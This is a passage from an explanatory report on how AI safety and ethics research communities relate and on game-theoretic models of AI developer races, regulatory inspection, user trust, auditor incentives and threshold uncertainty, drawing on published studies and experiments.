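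That agreement may partly reflect who took part. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI), which brings the two fields together. People who consider the other field's concerns imaginary are less likely to attend. The interviewees also volunteered, and most had some experience of research with human subjects. Bo and colleagues think the real difference over methods is larger than the one they measured, which is plausible, but they can't confirm it with this sample.

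Shared words can hide these differences. Many safety researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the intended goal, while ethics researchers ask who chose the goal and whose interests it serves. Roytburg and Miller's instructions to their language model defined safety research as work on making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. By that definition, a hiring program that reliably rejected women, as its owner intended, would be safe, though few ethics researchers would call it that. "Harm" can mean an output that a benchmark labels as harmful or the effect on a person who reads and acts on that output, so two teams could agree to reduce harm and measure different things.

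Career pressures and publishing venues reinforce the separation. Ethics researchers have two well-known conferences. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and much of it appears as preprints and blog posts. A junior researcher who combines the fields may have trouble satisfying either. One student interviewed by Bo and colleagues said their supervisor cared only about benchmarks and advanced AI. The student planned to include the social questions while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee feared that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss her human studies as "woman" research. Researchers in the full survey rated career effects low as a barrier to human research, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 4, so such pressure may be severe for only a few people. Where this pressure exists, it creates a coordination problem, because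 joint work is safe for a student only if enough supervisors, reviewers and employers already value it.

Respondents to that survey rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) as the most important barriers to research with human subjects. The ratings don't directly measure barriers to collaboration, but they help explain why technical researchers seldom try the other field's methods. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had planned a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. Bo and colleagues also point out that grant programmes for AI safety have often asked for technical work on alignment, which discourages researchers from proposing other work.

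Grant committees in general seem to favour narrower projects. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to one Australian funding programme between 2010 and 2014. They scored each proposal from 0 to 1 based on how evenly it was split among fields and how far apart those fields were, so a project combining biology and art scored higher than one combining biochemistry and genetics. They estimated from a fitted line that a proposal in a single field had about a 20% chance of funding, compared with 15% for one with the maximum score. The relationship held after they allowed for the main field, the institution and the number of applicants.

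The reason interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded is uncertain. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that reviewers from one discipline may be unable to judge how a project plans to combine several. Bromham and colleagues also consider this explanation, but allow that some interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused or not as good. Reviewers with broader experience would help only if the first explanation is right.

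Even when a project gets funding, outside experts may join too late to change it. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, call this the "parachute approach", in which a researcher from another discipline drops in to advise on one part of a project but has no say in its overall direction. If the makers of the tumour model consulted an ethics researcher after training it, she could tell them which patients it served badly, but it would be too late for her to decide whose scans to collect. The reverse also happens when scholars in the humanities ask computer scientists to build something that raises no research question of interest to computing. Cushing and colleagues write about cultural heritage and AI, and they draw on earlier literature and their own experience, so they can show how the problem arises but can't tell us how common it is.

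Collaboration is difficult even when everybody wants it to work. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects involving more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, tools and trained students. Their researchers also did less to divide up tasks and share knowledge, which statistically explained the poorer results. An earlier study of 62 projects, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, found that projects with more disciplines reported as many good results as the others, while projects with more universities reported fewer. If this also holds for AI research, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher in the same building may work together quite well, and the main difficulty is that they are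 usually in different institutions.

### Reasons to stay partly separate

Fully integrating the communities would have disadvantages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a forced synthesis would weaken. A second research field, like the hospitals' second model, is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Confrontation can also help by exposing an assumption that everyone on one side shares. Some disagreements are about values, and a joint statement that hid them would give governments a false impression of consensus.

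Some evidence suggests that people can cooperate without merging their professions. Cushing and colleagues describe a survey in which librarians, archivists and museum curators did not regard their roles as similar, yet many collaborated. Some cited the differences as a reason to collaborate, because they expected to learn more. In another study, of merged institutions in Australia and New Zealand, staff tended to retreat into their own disciplines when they saw the merger as a way to cut jobs.

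Forced integration could also be superficial. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to make a study look valid without designing it properly. If a conference required every safety paper to include human subjects, it would probably get many such studies.

Even so, neither community should ignore the other where their work overlaps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make a model both robust and private than to achieve either alone. A team that tests only its own safeguard could miss such conflicts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend joint work on particular problems and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should come closer together. Joint work is a more realistic aim than unification,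 but somebody would still have to take on the problems that neither community now regards as its own.

### What joint venues have achieved

IASEAI is the clearest attempt to give the two fields a common meeting place. Its 2026 conference attracted researchers from universities, companies, non-profit organisations and governments, and enough came from each field for Bo and colleagues to draw most of their sample from it. It is less certain whether the two fields worked together there. Roytburg and Miller noted in 2025 that IASEAI's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought the attempts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year", though these are only two people's opinions about a young organisation.

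Roytburg and Miller want such conferences to go further, with review panels drawn from both fields and sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Mixed panels would address the problem Bammer describes. Compulsory co-authorship would bring in the second discipline before the research was finished, but the collaboration could also be in name only. Neither large study of papers can show whether IASEAI has changed who works with whom, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025 and Roytburg and Miller stopped a few months later.

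## The games that developers play with one another

Even if safety and ethics researchers agreed on what AI developers should do, each developer would still have to decide whether to do it without knowing what its rivals would do. Game theory studies such decisions. It reduces them to a few choices and assigns each party a payoff for every outcome, a number representing how much that party values it.

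### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a powerful new model. Each can either restrain itself, by holding the model back until it has passed thorough safety tests, or race, by releasing it as soon as it works. The payoffs in the tables are invented, with A's listed first and B's second.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
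| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The games differ only in what a developer gets by racing against a restrained rival. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 5, perhaps because it takes the rival's customers. A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 5 rather than 4 if B restrains itself and 3 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 3, although both could have had 4. In the stag hunt, a developer that races against a restrained rival gets only 3, perhaps because the risk of an accident outweighs the extra sales. Each developer prefers to restrain itself if the other does, and to race if the other races. The five companies that would switch off a risky function if their rivals did were in a stag hunt.

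In the stag hunt, assurance that B will restrain is enough, because A then has no reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could still get 5 by racing, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of 2 for racing would reduce the 5 to 3, which is less than A gets from joint restraint. But if B races, A would still get 1 by racing and 0 by restraining, so the fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and A still needs assurance. Only a fine above 3 makes restraint the better choice whatever B does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but only some solutions to the stag hunt work in the prisoner's dilemma.

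Repetition can deter racing without a fine. Suppose A and B repeatedly face the same choice, and B will race in every later round if A ever races. By racing, A gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in each later round. The threat deters A if A expects at least one more round on average, which is true when the chance of another round is always at least one half. But the threat fails if B can't tell whether A skipped its tests, or if one release could put A so far ahead that the contest is over.

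### Why restraint gets harder with more developers

Now suppose that n developers are in a stag hunt, and that joint restraint pays each of them 4 only if all of them restrain. Racing pays 3 whatever the others do, and restraining while anyone else races pays 0. Let q be the chance that each other developer restrains. If they decide independently, the chance that all the others restrain is q^(n−1), so restraint has an expected payoff of 4 × q^(n−1). A developer should restrain only if

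q^(n−1) > 3/4.

When q = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 for three developers, so each should show restraint. With four developers it falls to 0.729, so each should race, even though none has become less trustworthy. With ten developers, q would have to be about 0.97 for restraint to be the better choice.

Small differences in belief can have large effects. If four developers each think that each of the others is 90% likely to show restraint, all four race, and their belief turns out to be badly wrong. If they had thought it was 91% likely, all four would have shown restraint.

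The assumption that developers decide independently also matters. Developers follow the same news, depend on some of the same investors and may be subject to the same laws, so their decisions are probably correlated. If so, q^(n−1) is no longer the chance that all the others restrain. With four developers, each still 90% likely to restrain, that chance can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if the other three always make the same choice, and 0.7 if one of them may race but never two at once. With three developers the range is 0.8 to 0.9, so restraint remains the better choice however their decisions are correlated.

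A weak connection between developers' choices can be enough to make restraint worthwhile. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that a shared event, such as a new law, leads the other three developers to make the same choice, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance that all three restrain then rises from 0.729 to just over 0.75. A common rule can therefore have this effect without making any single developer more likely to restrain.

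The calculation also assumes that one racing developer removes the benefit of restraint for everyone else. If restraint still yielded 4 when one other developer raced, because that developer was too far behind to matter, the relevant chance for four developers would be 0.972. The chance depends on how many developers could spoil the result, which may be far fewer than the number in the market.

### What makes cooperation likelier

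Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wanted to know when companies would cooperate on responsible development. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level while still competing in everything else. A company should do so if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is the chance that the other company cooperates, a is the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff for cooperating alone, c the payoff for defecting against a company that cooperates, and d the payoff when both defect. In the two-developer stag hunt, the condition is met when p is above 75%. In the prisoner's dilemma no value of p meets it.

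Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this condition. The table shows how changing one payoff by a single point affects the stag hunt.

| Factor | Meaning | Example | Value that p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate | p itself rises | 75%, as before |
| Shared upside | Joint cooperation is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | 60% |
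| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 1 | 67% |
| Low advantage | Defecting against a company that cooperates gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Shared downside | Joint defection is worse | d falls from 3 to 2 | 67% |

Drug companies don't generally compete by skipping safety tests, partly because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker, so companies gain less by defecting. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on other people. They also expect more trouble when the two leading developers are close together, since each can then gain more by cutting corners. Trust can grow or collapse by itself, because a company that shows less trust in a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it less.

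Trust has the opposite effect in an anti-coordination game, where each party does best by doing what the others don't, as with the repair of the shared tool. Closer relations between developers could therefore make joint restraint more likely but also delay work that any one of them could do alone.

Askell and colleagues admit that their analysis treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that companies see each other's conduct clearly. A real company can shorten its tests by a week without telling anyone, and may not think of this as defecting.

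### Adding speed and risk

The payoffs so far were given. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) derives them from the speed and risk of development. In its model, developers work towards "AI supremacy" in some field over a number of rounds. Safe play costs money and advances a developer at speed 1. Unsafe play avoids the cost and advances it at a higher speed, s. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize, which developers share if they tie. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one that plays unsafe half the time has half that probability. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, developers tend to adopt whichever strategy earns most.

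When the goal is near and the prize is large, the small costs and benefits hardly matter. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times as fast and keep their gains only with probability 1 − r. Measured as gains per round, safety is better for both if 1 > s(1 − r), or

r > 1 − 1/s.

If unsafe play is one and a half times as fast, this means a risk above 0.33. But developers who imitate success don't necessarily become safe at that point. Suppose that half of a developer's rivals are safe and half unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against the safe ones and nothing against the unsafe ones. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against the safe ones and half against the unsafe ones, and it does so faster. Safety earns more only if

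r > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is a risk above 0.78 at the same speed.

The two boundaries create three zones. Below 0.33, developers race and are better off for it, so a rule that forced them to play safe would lower their average payoff. Above 0.78, they play safe anyway, so a rule would change little. Between the two, they race even though all of them would gain from playing safe, and this is the only zone where regulation makes them better off. With more than two developers, the middle zone grows and the zone where they play safe voluntarily disappears, because a single unsafe developer can win the race.

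When the goal is far away, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and the chance of being caught playing unsafely matters more than speed. Han and colleagues find that developers can then be too cautious, so in some of these cases less monitoring would raise the average payoff.

They average the developers' payoffs. They also studied setbacks that the participants in the race share, and found similar zones when the goal is near, but their calculation leaves out people outside the race. The claim that regulation does harm below 0.33 therefore refers to harm to developers. If an unsafe system also injured the public, safety would be better for society at lower levels of risk, unless faster progress brought the public equally large benefits.

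The same payoffs also determine whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If its rival plays safe, a developer can expect s(1 − r) of the prize per unit of time by playing unsafe and half by playing safe. At a speed of 1.5, playing unsafe yields more until the risk reaches 0.67, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.67. Above 0.67 it is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by making the same choice as its rival. The remedy needed can therefore change when a racing developer itself bears more risk.

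### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, for a player who had always chosen unsafe development, and half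 that for one who had chosen it half the time.

Each round also paid a small amount. A player received 2.4 for playing unsafe against a safe rival, 2 if both played unsafe, 1 if both played safe and 0.6 for playing safe against an unsafe rival. Both players earned more when both played unsafe than when both played safe, so each round was a game called Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better if both played safe.

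The risk of a setback can create a dilemma over the whole race. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always play safe expect 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two who always play unsafe would expect 50 + 18 = 68 each, but they keep it only if they avoid the setback. Safety is better for both when 68 × (1 − maximum risk) is below 59, meaning the maximum risk is above about 13.2%. The treatment with a 10% maximum was therefore not a dilemma, and players who raced in it were not failing to cooperate.

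The table gives a player's expected payoff if both players had to choose one kind of development for the entire race.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

With these payoffs, a player in the 60% treatment should play safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do so. In the 90% treatment, a 3% chance is enough. If participants had chosen this way, they should have played safe much more often in the 90% treatment. But they chose unsafe development in 56% of their decisions in both treatments, and Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered comparison showed no difference between the two. A gambling task before the race also did not predict who would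 play unsafe.

One reason may be that players could change course between rounds. Against someone who always plays safe, a player can win by half a step with a single unsafe choice, at a small risk. Fernández Domingos and Han show that always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compared is to start safe and then copy the rival.

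In the 10% treatment, people played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two treatments. That comparison is less reliable than it looks because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results and ran it later, with a different mix of people. About 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

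The study's main conclusions come from unplanned analyses. The clearest finding is that participants tended to do what their rival had just done. If the rival had played unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a participant would play unsafe more than doubled. This doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because both players were also reacting to everything that had happened before.

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind leads to unsafe play is much weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the analysis estimated that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

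Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but their experiment can't show what less pressure would do, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. The participants also risked a few pounds of their own earnings, whereas a developer's decision can put other people in danger. The result most relevant to real developers is the habit of matching a rival, because people who do this will copy a rival's caution as well as its risk-taking.

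### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice 33% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, close to the 56% for humans.

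The averages don't show how much more varied the human play was. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, the human players showed all eleven. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. Telling a model to act as a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, while people's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference to how they played.

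Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, as it should have if more rivals made restraint harder. It was 16%, 27% and 22% for GPT-5-nano, and 84%, 87% and 84% for GPT-5.4-nano. This is a weak test of the n-developer calculation, because the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

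It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models may do better, but these results are no substitute for evidence about people. They do suggest that if a company let an AI agent make competitive decisions, the agent's behaviour would vary greatly with the choice of model and a sentence or two of instructions.

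### Which game real developers are in

Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI development is a collective action problem at all. A single risk may also fit more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 1,612 published descriptions of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 of them as involving strategic choices by several parties, and matched each of these to three games on average. The researchers had told it to include every game that plausibly fitted, which raises the average, but the result is still a reason to avoid choosing a game on the basis of a short description.

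The incentive to race depends largely on how valuable it is to be first. If customers stay with the first good product, or if one breakthrough could put a company years ahead, a developer gains a lot by racing past a restrained rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But Askell and colleagues also cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's work and mistakes. If that is true of AI, the temptation to race is smaller and the stag hunt is the better description. A developer also has less to gain by racing if it expects to bear the losses from an accident itself, rather than have the public bear them.

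Developers may be playing different games. At a speed of 1.5 in the model of Han and colleagues, a developer that puts its own risk at 50% faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 80% faces a stag hunt. The more cautious developer would restrain itself if it trusted its rival, but it has good reason not to trust it. In a group of four where restraint must be unanimous, one developer facing a prisoner's dilemma is enough to make the other three race, however much they trust each other.

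Outsiders cannot easily tell which game a company is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company has reason to call for restraint, because it gains if its rivals listen. It would also sign an enforceable agreement, because joint restraint has a payoff of 4 and joint racing a payoff of 3. A company in a stag hunt would do both too. The two companies would behave differently only if they could race without being punished and were confident that their rivals were restraining. Public appeals and joint pauses, such as those of 2026, are therefore weak evidence of which game companies are in, unless outsiders can also see what companies do when nobody can penalise them.

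Given this uncertainty, it would be unwise to rely on assurance alone. Inspections combined with penalties would work in both games if the penalties were large enough. But they take longer to set up than an exchange of promises, and if the game is a stag hunt, developers could lose time by waiting for them. It seems sensible for developers to start exchanging information that rivals can check while they build the penalties.

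### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some people object that describing AI development as a race helps create one. Askell and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that companies care only about profit, but they don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies as if they did can make it true. Han and colleagues likewise say that rhetoric about a race and how close it is to ending could strongly affect how the race develops.

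This could happen in a stag hunt. A developer that hears from politicians, investors and journalists that everybody is racing will think it less likely that the others will hold back. If its estimate of that likelihood falls below the threshold, it races, which gives its rivals real evidence that the reports were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk changes nothing, because each developer would race anyway. The objection is therefore strong only to the extent that developers would hold back if they could count on the others to do the same. Even then, more hopeful language would not be enough, because a developer that believed it and held back alone would get the worst payoff.

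The experiments provide little evidence on this point. Fernández Domingos and Han told all their participants that they were in a race with a competitor, so we don't know how many would have played safe if the instructions had described two companies developing a technology side by side. Pham and colleagues varied the story while keeping the rules the same. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unsafe play ranged from none to about a third of choices depending on the story, but this was the model that had trouble following the game. A useful next experiment would give two groups of people the same payoffs, but describe the game to one group as a race and to the other as a shared project.

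## How regulators, evaluators and researchers change the game

A large enough fine can stop developers from racing, but only if they expect to pay it. Somebody has to notice that a developer has skipped its safety tests, and checking costs money. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to check, based on what it expects developers to do. Users, evaluators and researchers also affect that decision, mainly through what they know.

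### A game between a developer and its inspector

Suppose the law requires a safeguard, such as a month of testing before each release. A developer saves 10 by skipping it but loses 50 if the regulator catches the breach. An inspection lowers the regulator's payoff by 2, and catching a breach raises it by 8, perhaps through public approval. The table gives the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

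| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer evades | −40, 6 | 10, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, and the regulator wastes 2 on each inspection. If the regulator stops, the developer evades, which makes inspection worthwhile again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides randomize, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices.

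Let y be the chance of an inspection. Evading is worth 10 − 50y and complying is worth 0, so the developer is indifferent when y = 10/50, or 20%. Let x be the chance that the developer evades. Inspecting is worth 8x − 2, so the regulator is indifferent when x = 2/8, or 25%. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects one release in five, and the developer skips the safeguard on one in four.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the fine doubles to 100, the developer is indifferent at an inspection rate of 10%, but evasion stays at 25% because the regulator's costs and rewards haven't changed. At first the higher fine leads developers to comply more often. Inspectors then find few breaches and inspect less, until evasion is as attractive as before. The public ends up slightly worse off, because undetected breaches rise from 20% to 22.5% of releases.

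Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for police and speeding drivers. He called the usual reasoning about fines the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because it treats a rational opponent like the weather, which doesn't react to anyone's plans. Rewards for good behaviour also fail to reduce evasion. If the government paid developers 5 for completing the tests, inspections would fall to 10% and evasion would remain at 25%.

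Evasion falls only when the regulator's own payoffs change. Reliable automatic test logs that cut the cost of an inspection from 2 to 1 would halve evasion, to 12.5%. If a parliament held the regulator answerable for the harm from a missed breach, lowering its payoff by a further 30, evasion would fall to about 5%.

### When a higher fine does help

The result holds only if the regulator keeps adjusting its inspections. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty can reduce violations until the police respond, and an agency with a fixed budget might take years to respond. The result also requires that the regulator gain the same amount from catching a developer, whatever the fine. If a fine of 100 brought bigger headlines and made a catch worth 16 to the regulator instead of 8, evasion would halve.

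It also matters whether the regulator can commit to inspections in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a limited number of inspections. If the inspector can commit to a strategy, the other party obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. In the example, a regulator committed to inspecting 21% of releases would make evasion worth −0.5, so developers would comply. With a fine of 100, it would need to inspect only slightly more than 10%, roughly halving the number of inspections needed. But inspectors would then find no violations year after year, and a finance ministry might question their funding.

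People may also reason less strategically than the theory assumes. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) notes that many field studies have failed to confirm that higher punishment reduces crime, which fits Tsebelis's argument. But *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) concludes from laboratory work that punishment does deter crime, because people don't think far enough ahead to cancel its effect.

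*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and heavy penalties make crime more likely to be the one that disappears. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, while medium ones work worst. When inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty makes no difference. A strategy that dies out in this model can never return, because nobody is left to copy. But a real developer can think of skipping a test without seeing a rival do it, so the simulation gives little reason to expect that heavy fines would end evasion permanently.

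### Users who can walk away

The inspection game leaves out the public. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes the public in a model with three populations. In each encounter, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. Over time, members of each population copy peers who earn more.

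Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers that are safe, and z the share of regulators that enforce. Safety costs a developer c, and an enforcing regulator imposes a penalty u on an unsafe developer whose product users adopt. By choosing safety, a developer therefore gains

uxz − c.

A regulator earns income when users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcement costs it k, plus v for each developer it punishes, so by enforcing it gains

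−k − x(1 − y)v.

This is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing, z falls to zero, and developers stop paying for safety however large the penalty is. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it benefits them on balance, and adopt nothing if it harms them.

Alalawi and colleagues examine two remedies. One is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which can lead to the same kind of cycle as in the inspection game. With their figures and full adoption, regulators benefit from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers are safe, regulators lose their incentive to enforce, and unsafe products return.

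The other remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only where the record is good. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its income, so it has a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer is safe. This led to widespread adoption of safe AI when enforcement cost the regulator 0.5 and adoption brought it 4, but not when enforcement cost 5.

These results are deduced from assumed payoffs, not observed in real regulators, and a different assumption can reverse them. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the same three parties but assumes that a government suffers a loss whenever it fails to regulate. In that model, the regulator acts whenever this loss plus the benefits of regulating exceed the cost. To tell which model better describes a particular agency, we would need to know what happens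 to its budget and leaders when it misses a problem.

Users can also check products themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user deals with the same developer repeatedly (ten times in the simulations), and each check reduces the user's payoff. Some users check every time and leave if the product is unsafe. Others cut back to checking a quarter of the time after three safe rounds. The model also includes users who always adopt, users who never adopt, and users who become distrustful after repeated bad results.

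Bashir and colleagues find three possible lasting outcomes: users avoid unsafe AI, adopt unsafe AI, or adopt safe AI. When users always adopt, safe development is stable only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety. But if unsafe AI harms its users, it is also stable for nobody to adopt it, whatever the penalty. Even an adequate penalty may therefore fail to bring about safe AI, because a developer without customers has no reason to pay for safety and users have no reason to try an unsafe product.

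Users' checks on whether a developer is safe can partly replace a fine if they cost little. In one simulation, low-cost checks led developers to become safe even though the penalty was only 0.1 and safety cost 0.5. An unsafe developer whose customer leaves after the first of ten rounds earns an average of 0.39 a round, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer that keeps its customer. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and when it cost 1, safety collapsed. The model treats the regulator's penalty as a fixed rule, so it leaves out the regulator's reluctance to inspect. It also assumes that a user who pays for a check learns the truth. People can check whether a translation is right, but they can't find out for themselves whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

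### Paying auditors for breaches that never happen

Specialist auditors could do such checks for users and governments. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private auditor to show that they meet the targets. In the main example, a good auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one detects nothing. Being good lowers an auditor's payoff by 1. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave, and in the cases that matter most they develop safely only under a good one.

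The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss a breach. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, auditors would earn the following.

| Auditor | What companies do | Earnings with a bounty | Earnings with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
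| Good | Develop safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor | Develop unsafely | 0 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good auditors deter the breaches that would have earned them money. Auditors therefore choose to audit poorly, and companies remain unsafe. A vigilant incentive pays auditors for deterrence, so any such incentive above 1 makes good auditing worthwhile.

Escape is harder when companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does. A good auditor then keeps its payment only if it catches both of two competing companies, which has a 36% chance of happening, and it would lose about 0.57 on average. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make good auditing worthwhile. Bova and colleagues warn that payments this large would also bring strict auditing to low-risk technologies.

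A vigilant incentive also depends on the government finding out that an auditor missed something. This is easy after a public accident, but a flaw that nobody has exploited yet could go unnoticed unless the government had capable testers of its own. Bova and colleagues accept this and present the market as an addition to public monitoring, not a replacement.

### What researchers know about where danger begins

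The discussion so far has assumed that every party knows what counts as unsafe. But nobody knows exactly how capable an advanced AI model must be, or how weak its safeguards must be, before a catastrophe becomes likely. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty, and two experiments on climate cooperation suggest that doing so can change which game people are playing.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg put people in groups of ten. Each person could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Members could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

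Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

The payoffs explain why. If the group knows the threshold is 150 chips and would contribute exactly that many, a member who withholds a €1 chip loses €15.05. Contributing is therefore stable once everyone expects it, as in the stag hunt. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A €1 chip is then worth €0.20 to the member who contributes it, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the fixed return, but €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty thus turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to contribute everything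 but each member does better to keep the €1 chips.

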